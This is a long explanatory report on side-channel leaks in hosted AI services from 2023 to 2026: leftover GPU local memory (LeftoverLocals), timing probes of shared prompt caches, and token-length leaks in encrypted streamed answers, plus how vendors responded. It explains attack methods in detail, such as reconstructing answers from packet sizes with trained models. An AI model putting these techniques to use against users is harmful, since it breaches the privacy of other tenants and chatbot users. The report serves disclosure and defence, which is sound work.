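# How side-channel disclosures changed AI serving defaults, 2023 to 2026

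## How shared AI services leak information, and what counts as a default

Most people who use a large language model reach it over the internet through a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs the model on its own hardware and charges for access. The hardware is expensive, so one machine often serves many customers, called tenants, and the software reuses earlier work where it can. Providers also send answers piece by piece so that users can start reading before the full answer is ready.

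Each of these habits can open a side channel, which is a way to learn protected data from something a system reveals incidentally, such as the size or timing of its messages. Side channels are much older than language models. Microsoft traces them to attacks on cryptographic hardware, in which an observer works out a secret key from a device's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing. From 2023 onward, researchers found side channels in AI services, the chips that run models and the software around them, and reported them privately to the companies concerned.

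### One request, from prompt to answer

When a user types a question, the application sends it to the provider along with instructions, tool descriptions and earlier turns of the conversation, much of which the user may never see. Together, these make up the prompt. Software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, because language models process and generate text as tokens.

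The model then processes the prompt on a GPU, a graphics processor that does many small calculations at once. For every token it computes "keys" and "values", numbers it uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201* gives the example "she sat by the river bank", in which "river" shifts the meaning of "bank" toward water and away from money. The stored numbers preserve that result for later tokens. Together, the keys and values are called the KV cache. The model needs this cache to write its answer because it produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it.

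Once the answer is complete, the provider can discard the KV cache or keep it to reuse for a later prompt that begins the same way. This reuse is called prompt caching. The provider sends the answer over an encrypted connection and usually streams it, meaning it sends small pieces as the model produces them.

Information can leak from the GPU's working memory, the stored KV cache and the encrypted connection, each to a different observer.

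### Data left in GPU memory

A GPU runs a model as a long series of short programs, each doing one operation such as multiplying two matrices. These programs use local memory, a working memory inside the chip. Reading from it is far faster than reading from the GPU's main memory, so programmers copy into it the data that a calculation uses repeatedly. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits on a leak from this memory, gives a typical size of 16 to 64 kilobytes per computing unit. A large AMD graphics card with 84 units has about 5 megabytes in total.

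When several tenants share a GPU, it generally finishes one short program before starting the next, which may belong to another tenant. This avoids the overhead of interrupting a calculation. But if nothing clears local memory between programs, the next one can read the data the last one left there. On an ordinary processor, the operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory. In 2023, Trail of Bits found that some GPUs lacked this protection, and reconstructed a chatbot's answers from the leftover data. Clearing local memory between programs stops the leak but slows processing somewhat.

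Few people can exploit this leak, because an observer must run a program on the same machine while the victim's program is using the GPU. An observer who does so can recover most of the answer's wording. Another user of a shared server or another app on the same device could do this. A customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model could not, because the provider runs its own programs on the GPU and accepts only text from outside. Trail of Bits judged that many cloud systems are probably unaffected because they give each customer a whole GPU or divide it physically, but it had no conclusive evidence.

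### Faster replies from a stored prompt

Many prompts begin with the same text. A company's support assistant, for example, may send the same ten pages of instructions before every question. Without prompt caching, the model processes those ten pages each time. With caching, the service compares the opening of a new prompt, called its prefix, with prefixes it has recently processed. Where the two match exactly, it loads the stored keys and values and computes only the rest. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If the cache holds "The quick brown fox jumps", the service can reuse the first four words for "The quick brown fox runs", but nothing for "A quick brown fox jumps", because it differs at the first word.

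The savings are large. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to store a prefix and a tenth of that ordinary price to reuse it. Over ten requests, a shared prefix therefore costs 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing it once, instead of ten times. Anthropic's guide to the feature, *Prompt caching*, lists $4 per million ordinary input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.20 per million reused ones.

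Caching also shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. In an OpenAI test, successful reuse cut this delay by 7% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 67% for prompts of more than 150,000. A long shared prefix is therefore much easier to detect from the delay than a short one.

A shared cache can reveal information about one customer's prompt to another through response times. Suppose a provider keeps one cache for all its customers. A law firm submits a merger agreement that opens with the names of the parties, Northgate Foods and Calder Mills, followed by 40,000 tokens of standard clauses from a published template. The model processes the document, and the provider keeps the computation. A few minutes later, a trader at another company, who suspects that Northgate is about to buy a rival, submits the same template with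 Northgate and Calder as the parties. The first token arrives in half the usual time. If the trader had named any other company instead of Calder, the two texts would have differed in the first line and the model would have had to process the whole document again. The trader never saw the law firm's prompt, but now has good reason to think that it named Calder.

The trader had to guess the text exactly, from its first token onward. An attacker can use this kind of cache only to confirm guesses, not to read the stored text. The risk is therefore highest when a prompt follows a known form with a few blanks, and much lower when someone wrote freely. Network delays and busy servers also make response times a less reliable signal. On a service that caches everything it processes, the guess itself enters the cache, so repeating it would bring a fast response whether or not it was right.

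Measuring the delay takes no special access. Gu and colleagues point out that a customer can request a one-token answer, so that the total response time is the time to first token. Sometimes timing is unnecessary. OpenAI and Anthropic charge less for reused tokens and therefore report how many were reused in each response, so anyone who shares a cache with the victim can tell from the usage figures whether a guess was right.

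Everything then depends on the cache scope, the group whose members can reuse one another's cached prompts. Gu and colleagues distinguish three scopes:

- If each user has a separate cache, nobody else can learn anything from it.
- If an organization shares a cache, one member can test guesses about another's prompts. A junior employee might probe for what the chief executive has been asking, although the organization at least chooses its own members.
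- If the cache is global, any customer can probe any other.

When OpenAI launched prompt caching, it stated that organizations do not share caches, and both OpenAI and Anthropic state the same in their current documentation. An outsider can test whether a provider's practice matches its documentation by timing enough requests, as Gu and colleagues set out to do in the autumn of 2024.

### The sizes and timing of encrypted packets

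AI services send answers over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic. An eavesdropper cannot read the encrypted data but can see how much of it passes and when. Rescorla (2024) wrote in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a draft revision of the protocol, that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". The draft was published as a standard in July 2026 (Internet Engineering Task Force, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026).

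Encryption does not hide a message's length because the common ciphers scramble the message byte by byte and attach a short code that reveals tampering. As Microsoft explains, the encrypted message is therefore as long as the original plus a constant. (Some older methods work in fixed blocks, often of 16 bytes, and so round the length up a little.) Suppose a service sends each token in its own message and the constant is 100 bytes. The token "No" makes a message of 102 bytes, and "Certainly" makes one of 109. An eavesdropper who subtracts 100 from the size of each message learns the length of every token in the answer, in order.

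Streaming makes this leak serious. A provider that sent a 300-token answer all at once would reveal only its total length, but streaming it can reveal the length of each of the 300 tokens and the time between them. Streaming lets the user start reading sooner but doesn't save the provider any computation.

The timing of the output leaks information too, partly because of another efficiency measure, speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Predictable text then comes out in quick bursts and surprising text more slowly, so the timing depends on the content. The February 2026 Schneier on Security blog post *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstract of a paper in which researchers watched encrypted traffic from open-source systems and identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding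 help, with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language.

Those who can watch a user's connection include the internet service provider, a government with access to that provider's equipment, and anyone on the same Wi-Fi network. None of them needs an account with the AI company, and the user cannot detect them.

The obvious remedy is padding, which adds meaningless data to a message to hide its true length. TLS 1.3 allows padding but leaves its use up to the software at either end. GnuTLS, a free TLS library, lets applications choose how much padding to add to each message. According to its manual, padding cannot hide the length completely because processing time may also reveal it. Providers began to pad streamed answers in early 2024, after researchers had shown what token lengths reveal.

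### How researchers report a leak

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher first reports such a finding privately to the affected companies and gives them a fixed time to repair the flaw, because publishing at once would alert attackers at the same time as customers. The researcher stays silent during this period, called an embargo, and publishes when it ends, whether or not every company has finished the repair.

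When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can handle the correspondence. Trail of Bits reported its GPU finding to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house for reports of security flaws. CERT/CC contacted the manufacturers, arranged a public identifier for the flaw and proposed a publication date of December 11, 2023. Some manufacturers asked for more time, and Trail of Bits moved the date to January 16, 2024, which by its count gave them 125 days in all. In its public note, CERT/CC directs readers to statements by Apple, AMD and Google, so customers can compare the responses.

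In October 2024, Gu and colleagues notified each provider where they had detected caching and gave them 60 days before publishing, though the actual wait was longer. Such a deadline gives a company a reason to hurry, but it also leaves customers using a leaky service for weeks or months without knowing it.

### Four kinds of response

A serving default is how a service, a driver or a serving engine (the software that runs a model and schedules its requests) behaves when the customer changes no settings. Most customers never change any, so a protection that is on by default covers nearly everyone, including those who have never heard of the flaw. Keeping a separate cache for each organization is one such protection.

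Other protections apply only if the customer turns them on. For example, OpenAI offers developers an optional label, `prompt_cache_key`, that separates cached prompts belonging to different users of the same application. The company says separate labels help prevent one user from probing another's prompts, but it presents the label mainly as a way to keep billing clear.

A company can also change only its documentation. This doesn't close the leak, but a customer who learns that a whole organization shares one cache can move sensitive work to a separate account. Gu and colleagues report that at least five providers made changes after the audit, including disabling cache sharing and updating documentation.

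The remaining possibility is no visible change. The company may have done nothing, or it may have fixed the flaw and told nobody.

A company's response can be hard to sort into one of these kinds because one company can have several defaults. Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organization, on its own service and on Microsoft Foundry. Customers who buy the same models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud get separation only between organizations. The risky feature itself can also be on or off by default. OpenAI caches prompts automatically on its supported models, while developers who use Anthropic's service directly must add a field to the request to turn on caching.

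A silent fix is especially easy to miss in a hosted service. A fix for a phone or a graphics driver comes in a numbered update that the owner has to install. When a provider changes its own servers, the customer installs nothing, sends requests to the same address and gets the same kind of answers. Only the timing or the size of the messages differs, and hardly anyone measures those. Even with devices, the evidence can be limited. When Trail of Bits retested Apple hardware on January 10, 2024, one iPad model appeared to have a fix. Apple first replied three days later, and did not say which patches it had sent to which devices. The researchers could at least retest a device they had. Nobody outside a provider can keep an old version of a hosted service, so a researcher who took no measurements before a change cannot take them afterward.

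## September 2023 to 2024: clearing GPU memory between programs

Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at Trail of Bits and an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, discovered the GPU leak. Trail of Bits named it LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), after the local memory it comes from. The leak affected GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination and AMD. The first three companies had fixed at least some products by January 16, 2024, when Trail of Bits published the finding. AMD began releasing a fix in May 2024, but the fix was still off by default in February 2026.

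### Why the data stayed behind

Data in a GPU's local memory stays there until another program writes over it. An ordinary program writes to local memory before reading from it, so it never reads what an earlier program left there. On the GPUs that leaked, nothing stopped a program from reading first. Such a read breaks the rules of GPU programming, but GPUs don't check for it or log it, so a victim is very unlikely to notice.

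Trail of Bits attributes this partly to the history of GPUs. Their makers built them for graphics, where speed mattered most and security flaws had rarely done applications much harm. The makers also changed their designs often and published little about how the chips behave. Trail of Bits knew of no common standard for how a GPU should handle sensitive data.

Writing zeros over local memory closes the leak only if it happens before the GPU starts anything else. Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs, but it used a separate program that waited in the same queue as everyone else's work. Another tenant's program could run first and read the data.

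Programmers could protect themselves by adding the clearing step to the end of each GPU program they write, but this is hard in practice. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, tends to remove the step because nothing reads the zeros afterward. Much GPU code also sits deep inside libraries that the programmer did not write. A fix in the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, covers every program at once, and Trail of Bits thought the fix belonged there.

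Web browsers already had a protection of this kind. WebGPU, the interface that lets web pages run programs on a visitor's GPU, clears local memory before a page can read it. When Trail of Bits ran its test through WebGPU on devices that otherwise leaked, it saw only zeros. But the browser's checks slow programs considerably.

### What the tests found

Trail of Bits ran its basic test on 11 devices with GPUs from seven makers. One program repeatedly filled local memory with a known number, and a second program, which had not written the number, looked for it there. The second program found the number on devices with Apple, Qualcomm and AMD GPUs, but only zeros on devices with Nvidia, Intel and Imagination GPUs. Some Arm devices returned other values, which Arm's engineers examined and judged not to be leaked data.

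A clean result on one or two devices is weak evidence that a maker's other devices don't leak. Google later found the leak on Imagination GPUs that Trail of Bits had not tested. Nvidia and Arm confirmed that their products did not leak, but Intel never replied, so the only evidence that Intel's GPUs don't leak is the Trail of Bits test of two of them.

To find out what an attacker could learn, Trail of Bits ran a chatbot on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large consumer graphics card. The chatbot used a 7-billion-parameter model and llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. Each GPU operation leaked about 5.5 megabytes, roughly the card's entire local memory. Each of the model's roughly 33 layers ran as a separate operation, so each query leaked about 181 megabytes.

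Much of this data consisted of fragments of the model's parameters. If anyone can download the model, its parameters aren't secret, but the fragments still reveal which model the victim is running. The data also included the last intermediate result before each word of the answer, which is about 4 kilobytes, small enough to fit entirely in local memory. An attacker with a copy of the same model can compute the word from this result.

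The reconstructed answers were readable, but some words appeared twice, some were missing, and sometimes a related word replaced the right one. In one example, the attacker's copy had "Facebook" where the original named something else.

This experiment has two limitations. Trail of Bits replaced one of llama.cpp's calculation routines with its own because the original stored data in a form that was harder to use. It said a more complex method would work on the original routine but did not demonstrate one. The attacker also needs a copy of the model. The parameters of models such as ChatGPT and Claude are secret, so this method would not recover their answers even from a GPU that leaked.

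The attack worked between users of a shared Linux server and between Docker containers, which keep programs apart on one machine. Phones were harder to attack because a malicious app generally could not use the GPU in the background while the victim's app was on the screen. It had to run beside the victim's app in a split view or swap places with it quickly.

### Four months of private disclosure

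Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on September 8, 2023, and CERT/CC began contacting the GPU makers three days later. AMD acknowledged the report on September 14 and Qualcomm on September 15. Nvidia answered on September 29 that its GPUs did not leak. Google and Microsoft, whose software runs on the affected chips, joined the process later.

On September 22 the report also went to the Khronos Group, the industry body that maintains the GPU programming standards Vulkan and OpenCL. Vulkan already required drivers to uphold any operating system guarantee that one program cannot see another's memory. Trail of Bits believed several platforms clearly violated this requirement. Khronos put the researchers in touch with the makers. Its president, Neil Trevett, said it was considering changes to its specifications and to its conformance tests, which check whether a product follows a standard.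 Trail of Bits disclosed in its report that Sorensen had been an invited member of Khronos since 2019, sponsored by Google.

Much of the news about fixes arrived in the last week of the embargo. Trail of Bits heard about patches from Qualcomm and Google on January 11, 2024, and from Apple on January 13. Google reported the Imagination leak on January 14, two days before publication.

### Fixes from Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination and Google

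Apple confirmed that its newest processors, the A17 for phones and the M3 for computers, contained fixes. The iPhone 15 did not appear to leak, although earlier iPhones had. A MacBook Air with the older M2 processor apparently still leaked when Trail of Bits retested it on January 10. Since Apple did not list the devices it had patched, owners of other older models could not tell whether theirs were safe. Trail of Bits includes Apple's January 13 reply in its report's timeline but states elsewhere in the report that Apple never responded. It may have written that passage before the reply came.

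Qualcomm fixed some of its GPUs with version 2.07 of their firmware, the software built into a chip. Trail of Bits warned that other Qualcomm devices might still leak. Qualcomm told users to install updates "as they become available from their device makers", so phone owners had to wait for the manufacturer to pass the fix on.

Imagination designs GPUs that other companies build into their chips. It included a fix in version 23.3 of its driver kit, which it gave to those companies in December 2023, before Google told Trail of Bits that some Imagination GPUs leaked data. The fix then had to go through the chip company and the device maker, an even longer route than Qualcomm's, and Trail of Bits did not trace how many devices received it.

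Google told Trail of Bits that ChromeOS, the operating system of its Chromebook laptops, would get protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs on January 16. The protections would be in version 120, the standard release, and version 114, the long-term support release. If Google kept to that schedule, some laptops with AMD chips had protection about four months before AMD began releasing its own. Trail of Bits does not explain how Google's protection worked or how it affected speed.

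As Trail of Bits describes them, all these fixes arrived through new hardware or ordinary updates, and none required the owner to change a setting.

### AMD's optional isolation mode

AMD told Trail of Bits that its devices still leaked at publication and that it was looking for a remedy. The same day, AMD published a security bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks* (2024), which rates the flaw as medium severity. The bulletin originally said that AMD planned to introduce a new operating mode from March 2024, according to a summary in Vulners' *GPU Memory Leaks* (2024), an entry in a database of security flaws. The current bulletin gives May 2024, and its revision history shows that AMD changed the month on July 30, 2024.

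The mode makes programs take turns on the GPU and clears the memory between turns. On Linux, which most AI servers run, it separates processes, which are running programs with their own protected memory, according to the kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* page. While one process uses the GPU's main computing engine, all others wait, whether they are drawing graphics or running a model. Between processes, a small program called a cleaner shader wipes local memory and the registers, the even smaller stores that hold the numbers currently used in a calculation.

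Taking turns makes the wipe possible, because clearing all local memory while another process was running would destroy that process's data. It also avoids the weakness in Mesa's method. An administrator can run the cleaner by hand, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, the cleaner finishes before the GPU accepts any new task. On a computer that people use one after another, the login system could run it each time someone logs out.

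AMD expects the mode to slow some systems but gives no figures. The slowdown depends mainly on how many processes would otherwise run at the same time. For example, four small models that each use a quarter of a GPU's computing units can normally run together. In the new mode, each runs alone and leaves three quarters of the units idle, so the same work could take up to four times as long. A server that runs one large model across the whole GPU slows down much less, because it is affected only by the clearing, which AMD says has the smaller effect on performance.

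AMD's engineers gave a more favorable account. Alex Deucher, who maintains AMD's Linux driver, wrote the first changes that added the mode. They include a note, quoted in Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver*, that the cleaner shader "helps improve GPU performance and resource utilization". The note as quoted contains no measurements, and it is hard to reconcile with AMD's own security bulletin.

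Nvidia and Intel GPUs returned only zeros in the tests, and Trail of Bits inferred that they already clear local memory between programs. Clearing by default is therefore practical on at least some designs. This doesn't settle how practical it would be on AMD GPUs, where the memory-clearing mode also stops processes from running side by side.

### A release spread over two years

AMD's first Linux changes supported only its Instinct accelerators, which are GPUs for data centers, according to Phoronix, a news site that covers Linux hardware. Phoronix presumed that shared cloud servers were the main reason. On June 4, 2024, AMD added commands for turning on isolation and clearing memory to ROCm, its software for running AI and other calculations on its GPUs (*ROCm 6.1.2 release notes*, 2024). The commands did not work properly at first, and ROCm 6.2.4 fixed them, according to AMD's *ROCm 6.2.4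 release notes*. AMD now recommends that version for its MI300A and MI300X accelerators.

AMD handled virtual machines separately. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer but shares its hardware with others, and cloud companies rent out many of their servers as virtual machines. The table gives the dates and versions from AMD's bulletin, as revised in July 2025.

| AMD product | Fix between virtual machines | Fix between programs on one system |
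|---|---|---|
| Instinct MI300X | May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| Instinct MI210 | June 9, 2025 | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| Radeon RX 7000 and 9000 cards | None listed | Windows driver of June 5, 2025 |
| Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 cards | None listed | Linux driver of May 21, 2025; Windows driver planned for October 2025 |
| Radeon RX Vega cards | None listed | Windows driver planned for October 2025 |

Trail of Bits ran its chatbot experiment on a card from the RX 7000 series. Owners who ran it on Windows so waited almost 17 months after publication, and almost 21 months after the first report, for a driver with the fix. Owners of older cards waited longer. AMD later rescheduled the Windows driver for the RX Vega series to December 2025.

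### Whether the mode is on today

AMD states in its bulletin, last revised in July 2025, that the mode is off by default and that an administrator has to turn it on. AMD uses the same mode to fix a related leak, and it repeats the statement in its bulletin on that leak, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*. AMD revised that bulletin on February 23, 2026, which makes it the most recent evidence on the default.

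The code of AMD's Linux driver is consistent with this. In April 2025, Deucher (2025), in *[PATCH 3/3] drm/amdgpu* replaced an on-off switch for isolation with several settings. If an administrator chooses none, the driver uses an automatic setting, which left isolation off both in Deucher's change and in a later version of the code, copied in codebrowser.dev's *amdgpu device.c*.

In June 2025, Deucher (2025), in *[PATCH 04/36] drm/amdgpu*, proposed making a "legacy" form of isolation the default on newer GPUs to help them recover from crashes. If programs take turns, the driver can restart the part of the GPU that has failed and disturb only the program using it. This legacy form does not clear memory, so adopting the proposal would not fix LeftoverLocals.

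The discussion of an earlier draft suggests why AMD might hesitate to go further. König (2025), in *[PATCH 01/28] drm/amdgpu* approved the change for AMD but expected complaints from people who run background calculations on the GPU. He was worried about making programs take turns, even without clearing memory between them.

Administrators who want the protection must also choose the right setting. The Linux kernel documentation's *Module Parameters* page lists three settings that turn isolation on. Only setting 1 provides the full mode. Setting 2 is the legacy form, and setting 3 leaves out the cleaner shader.

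### Other leaks in AMD GPUs

*Whispering Pixels*, a paper by Frederik Dermot Pustelnik, Xhani Marvin Saß and Jean-Pierre Seifert of the Technical University of Berlin, demonstrated a related leak, in which a program could read image data that another program had left in GPU registers. AMD published its bulletin on the leak in August 2024. The isolation mode wipes both registers and local memory, so AMD offered it as the fix for both leaks. It is off by default, and customers who don't turn it on are protected from neither leak.

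AMD treated a third leak differently. It affected global memory, the GPU's large main memory, where one process could read what another had left behind. Sorensen, Adelin Travers of Trail of Bits and Reese Levine of Santa Cruz were among those who reported it, as were Fabian Rauscher and Daniel Gruss. AMD said in its bulletin of February 25, 2025, *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, that Linux has included the fix since version 6.10 of its kernel, the core of the operating system. AMD mentions no setting that an administrator must turn on. Its Instinct accelerators did not have this flaw.

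The defaults probably differ because clearing local memory disrupts other processes more than clearing main memory does. A process usually holds a block of main memory for some time, and the driver can clear the block when it passes to another process while other processes keep running. Local memory passes between processes far more often, and AMD's way of clearing it requires the other processes to stop.

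### The effect on hosted AI

LeftoverLocals changed little for people who use AI over the internet, because most hosted models ran on hardware that did not leak. Trail of Bits found no leak on Nvidia's GPUs, which it noted in February 2024 appeared to dominate machine learning. It suspects the reason is an earlier disclosure, in which academic researchers showed that Nvidia's GPUs leaked data between programs, including from local memory.

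Trail of Bits thought many cloud systems were probably already safe, and it did not report any cloud company changing its practice because of the leak. Of AMD's changes, the virtual machine fix for the MI300X matters most to cloud customers because it protects those who rent separate virtual machines on the same hardware. It is unclear from AMD's bulletin whether the cloud company must also turn this protection on.

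The full mode would change little in a typical hosted chatbot, where one process often answers many customers. The driver clears memory when the GPU switches from one process to another, so it would not clear memory between two customers' questions in the same process. Leaving that memory uncleared does no harm as long as customers can send only text.

The people who most need the mode run their own programs on a shared AMD GPU, for example on a university server or in containers rented from a small cloud company. Most do not administer the machine, so they have to rely on its operator to turn the mode on.

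## February and March 2024: padding streamed answers

On February 1, 2024, sixteen days after Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, four researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel began telling AI companies about a leak that affected far more people. An attacker could exploit it by watching the victim's encrypted connection, without sharing a machine with the victim. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* that message sizes revealed the length of every token in a streamed answer, and that a language model could often turn those lengths into readable text.

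Researchers checked 15 services. Ten leaked token lengths, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, and three more possibly did. According to Kaspersky's *How hackers can read your chats with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot*, the exceptions were GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini, then named Bard, which did not send its answers token by token.

### From message sizes to sentences

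The leaking services sent each token as soon as the model produced it, without padding or compression. On the four services that Weiss and colleagues tested most closely, every message contained the whole answer so far plus a fixed amount of other data. An eavesdropper could subtract the size of each message from the size of the next to get the number of characters in the new token.

If an assistant replies, "I need more details about your rash.", the token lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1. "Need" counts as five characters because a token usually includes the space before the word, and the final 1 is the period.

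Many sentences fit any such list. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second. English has enough of these nouns to make almost 800,000 different sentences, and a paragraph has far more possibilities because it has more gaps to fill.

To narrow the choice, the attack first divides the list of lengths into rough sentences. It can do this because a token of one character is almost always a punctuation mark. Even the word "a" takes two characters with its space. The attack then uses two copies of T5, an existing language model, which the researchers had trained to translate token lengths into English. One copy handles the opening of the answer. The other handles each later segment and also receives the text guessed for the segment before it, since a sentence about applying itch cream is likely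 to follow another sentence about itch cream. Each copy produces several guesses, and the attack keeps the most probable one.

The researchers trained both copies on GPT-4's answers from a public collection of about 570,000 conversations. Training took about 12 days on one type of professional graphics card, so the attack did not require a large budget. The model identified the topic of 53% of openings after this training, but only 5% when the researchers trained it on ordinary web pages instead.

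The difference arises because AI assistants reuse many phrases. GPT-4 tended to open a recipe with "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for", and many answers to personal questions began with a reminder that it was an AI language model. Refusals can be especially revealing, because an assistant that declines a request often names what it is declining. The attack works only on the answers, since the user's question is usually sent as a single message, but the question is often obvious from the answer.

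### How much of the text came back

Weiss and colleagues report that, in a test on 10,000 GPT-4 answers with every token length intact, they accurately reconstructed 27% of opening segments (roughly the first sentence of each answer) and inferred the topic of 53%. For whole answers, the figures were 9% and 38%. When the researchers asked about topics outside the training data, the share of opening segments whose topic they could infer fell from 53% to 28%.

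The researchers scored each guess by how close its meaning was to the original answer, using a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1. They counted a score above 0.9 as an accurate reconstruction and a score above 0.5 as correctly identifying the topic. They based the lower threshold on a survey in which 100 people judged whether 50 guesses revealed the content or topic of the originals.

The lower threshold is generous. One original sentence warned that alcohol can harm "liver function", and the attack reproduced it with "sleep patterns" instead. This scored 0.66 and counted as a success. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user was asking about alcohol and health, but would have been wrong about the medical problem.

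The first version of the paper, *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), gave slightly higher figures of 29% and 55%, which Cloudflare and Kaspersky quote.

Results on real network traffic varied by service. The table gives the success rates for the openings of answers. Some services merged several tokens into one message at busy times, which hid the length of each token.

| Service | Topic inferred, tokens sent singly | Topic inferred, some tokens merged | Accurate reconstruction, some tokens merged |
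|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 38% | 36% | 14% |
| Custom assistants in OpenAI's marketplace | 53% | 50% | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot website | 41% | 30% | 6% |
| OpenAI API | Always sent in pairs | 18% | 5% |

The attack was least successful against OpenAI's API, which developers' own programs use to access its models. The API sent tokens two at a time, so an attacker could see only the combined length of each pair. Copilot put extra data of varying length before its answers, which hid the first two tokens. The attack still worked against Copilot, although the researchers had trained it only on GPT-4's answers.

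Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also runs AI models for customers, tried the attack itself. In *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, it says that it reproduced the researchers' examples but that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. It gives no figures. The finding fits the researchers' own results, which fell to 28% on unfamiliar topics, and suggests that 53% is near the most an attacker could expect in practice.

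Cloudflare also points out that an eavesdropper cannot check a guess against the real text, so a fluent but wrong sentence may look as good as a correct one. Later work weakens this objection somewhat. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, built a stronger attack of the same kind and found that the language model gave its reconstruction a noticeably lower probability when it had picked the wrong topic. An attacker could discard such low-probability guesses.

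Kaspersky thinks that even without padding, the attack probably could not reliably recover names, numbers, dates or addresses, because these depend little on the surrounding words. It also expects the attack to work less well in languages other than English, where tokens are shorter and their lengths distinguish fewer words. For example, it estimates that a typical Russian token is only a couple of characters long.

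Kaspersky also notes that the attack works on recorded traffic. Anyone who saved encrypted conversations before a service began padding its answers can still attack them, so the 2024 fixes protect only later conversations.

### Six weeks from report to publication

Weiss and colleagues contacted the companies behind all 15 services around February 1, the day they submitted their paper. They used the companies' bug bounty programs, which reward people who report flaws, or other confidential channels. Most of the companies acknowledged the leak and changed their systems within a month. Several asked for advice on fixing it, and the researchers checked whether their defenses worked. The researchers went public on March 14 through the news site Ars Technica, and Cloudflare published its own account at the same time.

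OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid the researchers, and Microsoft and Notion credited them, which gives others a reason to report privately too.

The researchers wrote repeatedly for six weeks to Anthropic, Perplexity, WriteSonic and CKSource, which makes a text editor with an AI assistant, but none of the four responded. They may have fixed the leak without replying. Perplexity's service was one of the three that only possibly leaked. Anthropic had protected its chat website by October 2025, when Zhang and colleagues listed Claude's website, along with ChatGPT's and Gemini's, among those that group and pad their answers. They do not say when the protection began. Neither Anthropic nor Perplexity appears to have explained publicly how it handled the report.

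It is also unclear how much of each service the companies fixed. Kaspersky reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had added padding. But according to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI padded only its chat website, while its API continued to rely on putting several tokens in each message. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or credit their disclosure, which began in June 2025, for the random padding that OpenAI and Microsoft added to streamed answers. OpenAI's first fix most likely covered people who used ChatGPT directly but not applications that other companies had built on its API.

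### Cloudflare's extra field

Cloudflare described its fix in more detail than any other company and illustrated both the leak and the fix with one example. In it, a customer asks a Llama 2 model on Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running models, to "tell me something about portugal". The first packet is 95 bytes and carries the token "Port", and the second is 93 bytes and carries "ug". Each packet contains 91 bytes of other data, so subtracting 91 gives token lengths of four and two.

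Workers AI sends each token in a JSON object, a small block of text made of labeled fields. The token is in a field labeled "response". Cloudflare added a second field, labeled "p" for padding, and filled it with a string of random length. The table shows the seven tokens in Cloudflare's example of a padded answer.

| Token | Characters in the token, with its space | Characters of padding | Total |
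|---|---|---|---|
| portugal | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| is | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| a | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| southern | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| European | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| country | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| located | 8 | 35 | 43 |

An eavesdropper can work out only the last column. The message containing "a" is now larger than the one containing "southern", and the two longest tokens are in two of the three smallest messages.

Cloudflare said that its change required no action from customers and was invisible to users. Customers' programs look up the "response" field by its label and normally ignore fields they do not recognize. If Cloudflare had instead added spaces to the tokens themselves, the spaces would have appeared in the answer unless every customer's program removed them. Extra fields still carry some risk, since Zhang and colleagues warn that departures from OpenAI's widely copied message format can cause problems in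 working applications.

Cloudflare made the padding a standard part of Workers AI, on by default for every customer. It also said it had seen no malicious use of the leak. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because an eavesdropper can record traffic without sending anything Cloudflare could notice.

Cloudflare also began padding answers from other companies' models when they passed through its AI Gateway, a service that sends customers' requests to model providers such as OpenAI and returns the answers. It did this to protect customers even if the provider had not fixed the leak. Cloudflare advised anyone unsure about a provider to send requests through the gateway, which gave other companies' customers a reason to use a Cloudflare product.

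The gateway can pad an answer only when forwarding it, so between the provider and Cloudflare the answer has only whatever padding the provider added.

There is a larger gap between the gateway's customer, often a company with its own application, and the people who use that application. Zhang and colleagues found that common tools for building such applications unpack the answer and stream it to the user again, token by token and without padding. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi network can then see the original token lengths. Applications built directly on a provider that pads its API have the same problem, so the provider's default protects end users only if the application preserves the padding.

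### The costs of padding, grouping and waiting

Weiss and colleagues suggested three remedies: adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups, and sending the whole answer at once. They warned that padding uses more bandwidth and that the other two make users wait.

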